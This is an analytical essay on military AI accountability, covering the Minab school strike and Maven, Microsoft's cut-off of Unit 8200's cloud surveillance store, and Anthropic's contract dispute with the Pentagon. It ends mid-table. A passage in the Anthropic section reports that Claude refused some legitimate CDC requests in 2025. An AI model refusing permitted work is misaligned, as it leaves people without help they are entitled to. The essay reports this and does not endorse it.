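Most of what the public knows about the causes of the strike comes from two news investigations, one by Bloomberg and one by the Los Angeles Times. Bloomberg's, published in September 2026, relies on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) retells it in detail from a partisan standpoint, and its headline goes further than the reporting. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes it more carefully. The Decoder describes the Los Angeles Times' findings.

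The trouble began with US target records, which still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility when the war started. The official target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated successor is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Target data has been out of date elsewhere too. In the mid-2010s, some of the data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

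Satellite images had shown the change for years. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that builders had added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017, and by 2018 images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

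According to The New York Times, the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the playground was already visible from space, so the imagery's age can't be the whole explanation. Either the imagery was poor, or the people who looked at it saw what the database label had led them to expect.

One analyst did notice the changes, and in 2019 recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database, according to the Los Angeles Times. Fusing 179 sources does not help if the one that matters is missing, or if nothing shows the user that two sources contradict each other.

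The last chance to catch the error came shortly before the attack. Bloomberg's sources said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. No specialist in civilian harm looked at the site. It is unclear whether anyone ordered the optional vetting, although a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

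The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* summarises a harsher account from CNN's sources. They said that senior commanders had been warned that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was out of date, and had ignored the warnings for the sake of "expediency". If they are right, the commanders knew of the risk and accepted it, which is a different kind of failure from trusting software too much. The officials are anonymous, and only the Pentagon's own records could confirm their account.

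### The civilian-harm staff and the cuts

The specialists who did not review Minab were part of an effort that Congress had required. A 2018 act required the Pentagon to appoint a senior official for civilian casualties and adopt a policy on them, and a later act required it to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to carry this out. According to Michigan Public (2026), the specialists' daily work was to check that proposed targets were military, tell commanders how many civilians lived nearby, suggest smaller weapons and help draw up "no strike" lists that included schools.

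About 200 people did this work before the cuts, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, a repost of ProPublica reporting. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the number fell to fewer than 20. Central Command's own team went from ten people to one, but Hvylya, citing The Economist, says it shrank to a third of its earlier size. The two figures may describe different times, because Central Command restored a few posts after the war began.

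The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) examined the plan in a report dated 13 May. In February 2025 two senior officials had proposed shrinking or abolishing much of it. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but in the meantime staff left, the steering committee stopped meeting and the Army ended its funding for a shared database of civilian-harm incidents. The Army also stopped paying instructors for "red teams". A red team's job includes challenging a planned target to prevent mistaken identification, so one might well have asked how old the Minab picture was.

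The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon may be failing to comply with the policy that the law requires, and asked for a plan to fix this. The under secretary for policy refused to write one. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader that "you are in violation of the law right now", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. The Intercept (2026) reported that the former head of harm assessments at the Center called the inspector general's report a "whitewash" for playing down the damage.

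The cuts removed a check, but it is less certain that the full staff would have saved the school. The faulty entry survived from 2022 to early 2025, while the teams were growing and had support. The effort was also never complete. The inspector general found slow hiring, a steering committee that named the responsible offices only in December 2024, and commands without standard training against cognitive bias. But the war gave reviewers a new reason to examine Iranian sites, and listing schools near planned targets was part of their job. Because the school had a website, a team of ten with some weeks of warning would have had a fair chance of finding it, while one person had very little chance.

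### How much of the failure was AI's

In the first weeks, officials mostly blamed human error in wartime. They told The New York Times in March that the mistake was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology." Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, agreed, and Albergotti argued that software would probably have avoided the mistake. A program can compare old and new satellite images of every site on a list and search the web for each address, which overworked analysts don't do.

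By September, people involved in the Pentagon's review cited overreliance on software as one of several causes. They told Bloomberg that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some staff at Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. None of these people said the software ordered the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

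These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People created the false entry and failed to correct it years before anyone used Maven in Iran. The software then presented the entry as a recommendation. The recommendation adds no evidence about the building, but a hurried officer may read it as a sign that someone or something has checked the entry.

How well Maven recognises objects is therefore mostly irrelevant here. Air Force Times cited the Pentagon's 2024 accuracy figures after the strike, but those concern labelling objects in images. Even a perfect detector would have made no difference if nobody ran it on a recent image of the site. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers who notice an anomaly normally request such a comparison by computer vision. It is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab, and the old record gave reviewers little reason to.

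Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, warned Albergotti about "short-circuiting critical human review" by relying on machine outputs, and told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for it. If he is right, the software appealed partly because it made up for a shortage of trained staff, and that shortage also left fewer people able to notice its mistakes.

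### Palantir's answer and its new function

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has a strong case on the data, because it did not write the entry for Minab and has no authority to correct a military database.

Palantir's case is weaker on how users see that data. Whoever designs the screen decides whether a recommended target appears with the date of its last image, a warning that two sources disagree, or only a rank and a suggested weapon. Staff who relied on Maven to catch outdated records were using it for something outside its function, by Palantir's account. This comes close to untested use, though outsiders cannot tell without the training material whether staff had been warned.

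After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Erfan reads this as fixing the gap that contributed to the strike. The change shows that a developer can influence how an army uses its software well after delivery, even on a classified network, by changing what the next version checks. It isn't an admission of fault, since a company can improve a product that worked as specified.

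How much the function helps will depend on details that neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published. A flag might block a target until a named officer clears it, or it might be a coloured mark that people learn to ignore. Investigators could review the flags that users overrode, but only if the system logs them. The function can compare only the sources it is connected to, so it too could have missed the analyst's 2019 note. One remedy that some targeting experts favour, according to the Los Angeles Times, is an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps that sends anomalies to a person.

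A better check could also make staff less careful. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets rest on outdated records and the function catches eight. Officers who have seen it work eight times may approve the remaining two with more confidence than before. Planting outdated records in an exercise would show how many the software and its users miss.

### How much time there was to check

A day has 86,400 seconds. If one person had reviewed 1,000 targets in sequence during the first 24 hours, each would have received about 86 seconds. Twenty people working in parallel, the size of the Army corps's targeting cell, would have had about 29 minutes for each. In general,

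time per target = number of reviewers × time available / number of targets.

Reviewers may also have started before the war. Albergotti's sources said that people normally recheck planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The table shows both cases, assuming everyone works without a break.

| Reviewers | 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 1,000 targets in 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | Just under 3 minutes |
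| 10 | 14 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 58 minutes |

None of these figures measures what happened, so it would be wrong to say that an officer approved the Minab strike in 86 seconds. The number of people who reviewed targets for the first day is not public. Many of the sites had been on Central Command's lists for years, and lawyers and analysts could have examined them long before February. Reviewers also don't divide their time equally, because an isolated radar station needs less thought than a building in a town.

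If a proper review took four hours, 1,000 targets would need 4,000 hours of work, and 20 people working around the clock would need more than eight days to finish. They could meet the first day's pace only if most of the checking had happened earlier, or if they gave most targets a brief look. The one remaining civilian-harm specialist at Central Command could not have fully reviewed the list. The earlier team of ten would still have had to hurry, but it could have picked out the sites in towns and spent its time on those.

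Speed does not fully explain what happened at Minab, however. A reviewer with a recent satellite image or a web browser could probably have found the school in the 29 minutes of the second example. There seems to have been no instruction to check a current source for every target, and no one whose job was to refuse approval until that was done.

### The investigation and the wait for its results

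Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible, according to Bloomberg. Associated Press (2026) also reported that the military had evidence almost at once that the site of the school had been struck. President Trump publicly suggested that Iran was to blame, but Reuters reported on 5 March that an internal inquiry pointed to US forces. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March the preliminary finding that outdated targeting data had led to the strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued the next day that using such old intelligence showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require.

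The military gave the formal investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who sent the findings there in April. Central Command then let only a few officers see the interviews, CNN's sources said, although commanders still ordering strikes on Iran could have learned from them. By early July nobody had ordered the broad intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. One source said the review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a similar review of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted the president and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency lost his job.

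Members of Congress have mostly had to write letters. More than 120 Democrats asked Hegseth in March about the use of AI in the strikes. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that in July more than two dozen senators demanded an unclassified account within a week and a plan to prevent a similar mistake. The senators wrote that, if Iran's toll of 175 is correct, Minab would be the US military's worst civilian casualty incident since 1991, when it bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed more than 400 people. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, had told Congress in May that the case was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base, and Trump had said on 24 June, "I don't think it was us."

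The most formal outside finding came from the UN. On 17 September its fact-finding mission on Iran, which the Human Rights Council created in 2022, said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime. The mission had written to Washington three times and got no reply, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). News reports differ on which crime the mission named. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes it as citing "launching an indiscriminate attack", while EconoTimes quotes it as citing the targeting of a civilian object.

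Anzalone adds that the mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base hit the school by accident. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) says the investigators found that US forces acted recklessly. Both findings are consistent with the reporting on the database if US forces aimed at the school building without taking enough care to find out what it was. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial, and the mission cannot punish anyone.

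The strike did not set Maven back. On 9 March, nine days after the strike, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that the platform would become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. The department has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in the 2027 financial year.

Hegseth's advisers told staff that the Pentagon's report, which had been nearly finished for months, would not be released until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Representative Jason Crow had asked Hegseth to name a publication date by 26 October. As of 23 October the Pentagon had not announced one, and it does not appear to have released the report since.

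## Microsoft and the Israeli army's store of intercepted phone calls

Nobody outside the US military could have seen or stopped the strike on Minab, but Microsoft was better placed to see and stop what the Israeli army was doing, because some of the army's data was on Microsoft's servers. In September 2025 the company switched off cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, after journalists reported that the unit kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls there. Four months earlier, Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military and found nothing wrong.

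### From intercepted call to searchable text

Unit 8200 is roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, based on a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Israeli outlet Local Call, reports that the unit could once store only the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to keep everyone's calls, but the army's servers could not hold them. In late 2021 Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and engineers from both sides then built a separate area for the unit within Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour". Microsoft says the meeting was about cybersecurity, that Nadella attended for ten minutes, and that it did not know of any surveillance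 of civilians.

Nobody can listen to that many calls, so the recordings are of little use until software turns them into text. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press, in an investigation carried by Fortune (2025), that the army used Azure to transcribe and translate calls, texts and audio messages. The officer could then search the text for conversations such as people giving each other directions, and use the army's own AI systems to pinpoint where they were. The military's use of commercial AI products rose nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Fortune reported in May 2025. A mistranslated sentence is equivalent to a false detection in drone video, and it can reappear in any later search.

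Leaked Microsoft documents suggest that the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on servers in the Netherlands by July 2025. +972 Magazine converts this to about 200 million hours of audio, but some of the data may not be audio, and dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft. CTech's *Microsoft cuts off Israel’s Unit 8200 from cloud services after surveillance revelations* gives a figure of about 8,000 terabytes for Unit 8200's calls alone.

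Three intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the army had used the store to plan deadly airstrikes in Gaza and had often based arrests in the West Bank on its contents. One officer said that when the army wants to arrest someone but lacks a good enough reason, it finds an excuse in the store. Other sources said the project had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives. The published accounts do not identify any particular strike planned with the store or any attack it helped prevent, so outsiders cannot test these claims.

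### Twenty seconds for each name

Whether a bad transcript leads to a death depends partly on the people who check a target before a strike. The best-known evidence about how the Israeli army does this check concerns Lavender, a system that scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to be militants. Its inputs reportedly include intercepted calls, though it is not public whether any came from Azure.

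Six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender to +972 Magazine and Local Call in 2024. *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that, by their account, the system at one point flagged up to 37,000 Palestinians, and the army adopted its results with minimal scrutiny in the first weeks of the war. One source said staff often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

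At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The check would catch some gross errors, such as when a militant's wife now uses his phone, but it does not test whether a man belongs to an armed group, which is what Lavender is supposed to estimate.

The army disputes this account and says that such systems assist analysts without replacing human decisions. Both accounts could be true, because an analyst can formally make every decision and still add almost nothing to the software's score. Officials later described this form of overreliance at Minab. The 20-second figure comes from a single source, and only the army's approval logs could show how typical it was.

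### From "no evidence" to the cut-off

Microsoft could not see that final check, but it could examine its own dealings with the army. After the Associated Press investigation and protests by employees, it reviewed them internally and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. Employees who had campaigned against the contracts complained that the company had not engaged with them during the review, according to eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?*.

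The joint investigation appeared on 6 August. Nine days later, Microsoft said the Guardian's report raised "additional and precise allegations" and opened a second review, supervised by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. It also said its standard terms prohibited the storage the Guardian had described.

Microsoft's rule bans uses that facilitate mass surveillance of civilians. It applies even if the customer's law allows such uses, unlike the "any lawful use" terms that the Pentagon now demands from its suppliers. Microsoft's public statements do not define where targeted interception of suspects ends and mass surveillance begins. Storing the calls of most of a population would probably count as mass surveillance under any definition, but a smaller store might not.

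On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith wrote that the review had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. AP News' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that the review had determined that the products were helping to carry out mass surveillance, which Smith did not say outright.

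Microsoft therefore enforced its ban without publicly finding that the ministry had broken it. It gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, which put the burden of proof on the only party able to open the files. Microsoft has not said whether the ministry supplied any evidence.

The review's final outcome came in June 2026, in Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft announced five changes:

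- stricter review of national-security deals before it signs them
- a closer look at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the US
- periodic reviews of its policies as circumstances change, for instance when a project grows or a conflict begins
- more guidance for employees on acceptable use
- a channel called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report concerns anonymously

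The reporting channel might have revealed the project earlier, since engineers were working with Unit 8200 almost daily. None of the changes would let a reviewer see what a customer stores.

Microsoft had promised in August 2025 to publish the factual findings, but its summary covers them in a few sentences, and the company has not released Covington's report. A coalition of legal groups demanded the full findings on 7 December 2026, the day before Microsoft's annual shareholder meeting, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026).

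### Auditing a customer without opening its files

Covington reviewed Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Neither the law firm nor Microsoft looked at anything the ministry had stored. Microsoft cites customer privacy as the reason, which is a serious concern because a hospital or a foreign ministry would hesitate to use a cloud whose owner opened customers' files whenever a newspaper made an accusation.

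Such records can still show a good deal.

| Source | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Which services the customer bought and which uses the terms forbid | What the customer does with them |
| Billing and usage data | How much data, in which country, and which AI services | Whose calls they are and why the army kept them |
| Emails and meeting notes | What employees knew or suspected | Whatever they avoided writing down |
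| Interviews | Context that no document contains | Secrets that employees may not or will not share |

The volume of data alone can suggest how many people were recorded. If the unit's 8,000 terabytes were all phone audio, they would hold about 140 million hours at +972 Magazine's rate of conversion. Over three years, that would average about two and a half hours a day for each of 50,000 suspects, or a minute and a half a day for each of five million people. The second figure is far more plausible, and an auditor could have made this estimate from a storage bill. The result would change if much of the data were video or documents, but it would have justified asking the customer some questions.

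Smith gave one explanation for why the journalists found more than the first review did. He wrote that the Guardian's sources included people outside Microsoft who "had information we could not access" because of the company's privacy commitments. He is surely right about the content of the files. Officers in Unit 8200 knew that the files were phone calls, whose calls they were and what the army did with them, none of which would have appeared on an invoice.

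But it explains only part of the failure, because the 11,500 terabytes and the account of the 2021 meeting appear in Microsoft's own documents, where the May reviewers could in principle have found them. The reviewers may have been looking for evidence of harm to people in Gaza, the subject of public debate at the time, and a large storage account is not obviously evidence of that. They may also have searched for the wrong words. According to Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, Microsoft engineers had been asked not to refer to Unit 8200 by name, so a search of emails for "8200" could have missed much of the project.

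Local employees may have known more than headquarters. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to be told exactly what the data was, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". A team from Microsoft's headquarters later went to Israel to examine whether the subsidiary had been open about the ministry's use of its systems. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that the subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026 after this investigation, as did several managers responsible for governance. The Decoder notes that Microsoft's final summary does not mention the departures. An audit that relies on interviews depends on the candour of the people interviewed, and these managers were working with a customer that Microsoft expected to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars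 over five years.

Microsoft openly acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry runs in other companies' clouds. Its May finding of "no evidence" therefore covered only part of the army's computing, and even there it meant only that the reviewers had not found misuse in the company's paperwork.

An auditor could learn more without listening to any calls by asking the customer to disclose how many phone lines the recordings come from, how long it keeps them and how it selects them. A contract could also let an agreed third party inspect a sample once usage passes a certain level. An intelligence service might well refuse such terms if it could use another provider.

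### Where the data went

Unit 8200 apparently had somewhere else to store its data, and seems to have moved it during the fifty days between the first article and the cut-off. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* describes up to 8,000 terabytes leaving the Dutch data centre in haste after the article appeared. Sources said the data might be going to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division. Neither Amazon nor the army commented.

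Berger's *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (2025) reports that Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had backed up the data in time and that the army had lost no operational capability. The officials had an interest in playing down the damage. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) suggests that intelligence analysis might become less efficient for a time, but cites analysts who did not expect the move to paralyse the unit. There is no public evidence that the surveillance stopped.

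Microsoft continued most of its other work for the ministry. Smith said the decision did not affect cybersecurity services, and a spokesperson for the employees' campaign told SiliconANGLE (2025) that "the vast majority" of the military contract remained intact. Globes reported in May 2026 that defence units had since moved a significant part of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simpler products such as desktop software. The ministry's contract is due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale.

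This shift may make the next cut-off harder. Amazon and Google hold Nimbus, the Israeli government's main cloud contract, and are believed to have accepted terms that make it difficult for them to cancel on their own initiative. The EFF, a US digital-rights group, urged both companies to follow Microsoft's example, but they may have given up much of their freedom to do so. The Pentagon found another supplier when Google left Project Maven, but the Israeli army may have found suppliers that cannot easily leave.

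Berger nevertheless sees companies as a necessary check, because courts and government agencies tend to defer to the security services in wartime, but expects that frequent cut-offs would lead those services to avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones. So far the Israeli case fits that expectation better than the view of companies as a check, although the army has only exchanged one American supplier for two others. A joint refusal by all three companies would have more effect, but perhaps not for long, because the unit might buy its own servers. A source familiar with the project told +972 Magazine that doing so would have cost much less than using Microsoft's.

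Outsiders can also turn to courts and regulators in the countries where the servers are located. In 2022 Israel's justice ministry warned that lawsuits abroad could force cloud companies to hand over the army's data or restrict their services. On 7 December 2026 two campaign groups, The Rights Forum and Eko, asked the Dutch data protection authority to act against Microsoft over a different Israeli military system. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* describes the system, Al Munasseq, as an app that Palestinians must use to request permits to work, pray, visit family or get medical care. Permit holders must prove that they have returned to the West Bank by sending a selfie with their phone's location switched on, according to Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers*.

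The day after the cut-off, Amnesty International (2025) had urged Microsoft to investigate all its contracts with Israel. The evidence about the app again came from inside the company, in a whistleblower's technical records. Amnesty's Security Lab examined the records and confirmed that Microsoft servers in the Netherlands handle important functions of the app. The Dutch authority could go further than Covington did, because European data protection law lets regulators demand access to the personal data itself.

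## Anthropic's contract limits and the Pentagon's demand for any lawful use

Microsoft could enforce its ban on mass surveillance because the Israeli army stored its data in Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic, the US company that makes the AI model Claude, had a similar ban in its terms for the US military, along with a ban on fully autonomous weapons. But it had no way to shut off the military's access. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both limits and allow any lawful use. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether the declaration was legal.

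### What a language model adds to sensing

Claude is a large language model, software that reads and writes text. It is mainly useful for sensing after other software has produced detections, transcripts and database entries. An analyst can then ask in plain language which vehicles stopped at two particular addresses last month, and get an answer with a summary of everything known about their owners. US staff used Claude for such searches and summaries in the Maven Smart System.

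Unit 8200's stated goal was to store a million intercepted calls an hour. If an average call produced 450 words of transcript, that would make 450 million words an hour, and keeping up would take 30,000 people reading nonstop at 250 words a minute. Keyword searches let agencies skip most of the text, but they find only the words that someone thought to look for. A language model can go through all of it and connect a remark in one call to a camera detection or a purchase.

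AI that screens calls on a large scale also makes mistakes on that scale. If it screened a million calls an hour and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would produce 1,000 false leads every hour.

### The two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The best account of the terms is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which news reports usually call fully autonomous weapons.

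These limits are narrow. Neither would obviously have applied to the strike on the school in Minab, because the strike took place in Iran and, according to Petraeus, a person probably approved it. The ban on surveillance of Americans would also not apply if a US agency stored the calls of a whole foreign population, as Unit 8200 did.

For a long time the Pentagon did not treat Anthropic's contract limits as dangerous. While the limits were in force, it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

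### How the negotiation failed

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction, and Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

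On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

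Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Both allowed the military six months to phase Claude out. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made a deal with the Pentagon within hours, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*. US forces were still using Claude when the war with Iran began the following day.

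Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### The government's case

The government mainly argues that Congress, the courts and elected officials should set the limits on what the military may do, not Amodei, whom voters did not elect and cannot replace. It adds that if every supplier set its own rules, officers would have to know which rules applied to which tool, and companies could add more later. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told an appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute,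 who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) he objects to a vendor of critical software that "reserves control over lawful military uses".

This is a serious argument, and Anthropic partly agrees with it. In his public refusal, Amodei said that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Anthropic answers that it was only declining to sell its product for two purposes. It had announced these limits in advance, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That offer helps less once a model is built into many systems, because switching takes months, which gives the supplier some leverage.

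The government's argument is weaker where it assumes that the law will catch abuses. On a classified network, the Pentagon's own lawyers usually decide whether a use is lawful. The people affected seldom learn of it, so they cannot sue. In practice, "any lawful use" often means any use the department considers lawful. This is a good reason for stronger outside oversight of the department, but it doesn't show that a software company should provide that oversight.

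The government's other argument is that depending on such a supplier is dangerous. In a four-page memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The evidence in court contradicted this. Anthropic hands over a finished model, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before they approve it. After that, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or replace it with a new version unless the Pentagon agrees to the replacement. The government stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could disable Claude remotely and argued instead that it might secretly tamper with a future version.

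Tampering of that kind would be hard to rule out. Government lawyers said in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them the way it evaluates hardware, Huamani reported. A model can indeed pass every test and still fail in conditions that nobody tested. But this is true of every supplier's models, and the government conceded that Claude is not inherently riskier than the others.

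Two smaller incidents support the government's case better than the memo does. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked to fix the problem, and nothing suggests the refusals were deliberate, but they show that a model's training can obstruct legitimate government work. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to a limit. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it would be unworkable for an officer with minutes to act.

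Accepting any lawful use would remove such calls, but the Pentagon would still depend on its supplier. A supplier with no objections to military work can still go bankrupt, raise its prices or change owners. Apple bought the company that maintained Maven's early algorithms, and that work ended without any dispute over ethics. Buying from several suppliers and keeping systems easy to switch would protect the Pentagon against all of these risks.

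### Anthropic's case on autonomous weapons

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is mainly technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. In an email of 15 January, he wrote that Anthropic based the proposed limits on its knowledge of "how these particular models behave" and was not second-guessing the military's expertise.

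A developer knows things about its model that a customer can't easily find out, such as what it was trained on and where it tends to fail. Language models sometimes give confident wrong answers, and the risk grows when they act without supervision. But the Pentagon knows far more about weapons and battlefields, and it could reply that it tests weapons itself and would reject one that didn't work. No public test shows how Claude would perform in such a weapon, so outsiders must rely on general evidence about AI errors.

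The Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the limits would have had little effect on its plans. But the Pentagon would need Anthropic's consent to change limits written into a contract, whereas it can change its intentions without telling anyone.

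The limit would still have led to disputes over borderline cases. A drone that keeps following its target after losing its radio link might count as autonomous, and so might a defence system that fires at incoming missiles automatically. The wording also depends on whether a person is involved, but a person who approves targets in a few seconds may add very little reliability. The objection concerns what Claude can do now, so if models become more reliable than soldiers at some task, Anthropic will need a different reason to refuse.

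### Anthropic's case on surveillance, and the data anyone can buy

Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance becomes stronger as models improve. Amodei argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Commercial data is the clearest example. US companies sell records of where phones have been, what people buy and which cars pass which cameras. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. The ruling did not settle whether an agency may buy similar data from a broker, and agencies have taken the view that they may.

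Suppose an agency buys a file of phone locations without names. If a phone is usually at one house at night and one office during the day, the agency can usually match it to a person through property and employment records. It can then add the person's purchases, car journeys and public posts to a profile. If each profile took an analyst an hour, profiling a million people would take 500 analysts a year. The need for so much labor has protected most people's privacy better than any statute. A language model could do most of the work in a small fraction of the time, and each step might still be legal.

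Under "any lawful use", a supplier that learned of the million profiles would have no contractual ground to object if buying the data was legal. References to existing law would not help, because that law may permit the project. Under Anthropic's limit, the same project would very probably be a breach.

The government can fairly answer that Congress should close the gap. A company's rule binds only that company's customers, and the Pentagon can buy from a rival. The term "mass surveillance" is also vague. Searching purchased data for a few suspected spies means processing many other people's records, and the two sides could disagree about whether that counts as mass surveillance. But until Congress closes the gap, contract limits may be the only ones that apply.

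### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had based the designation on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
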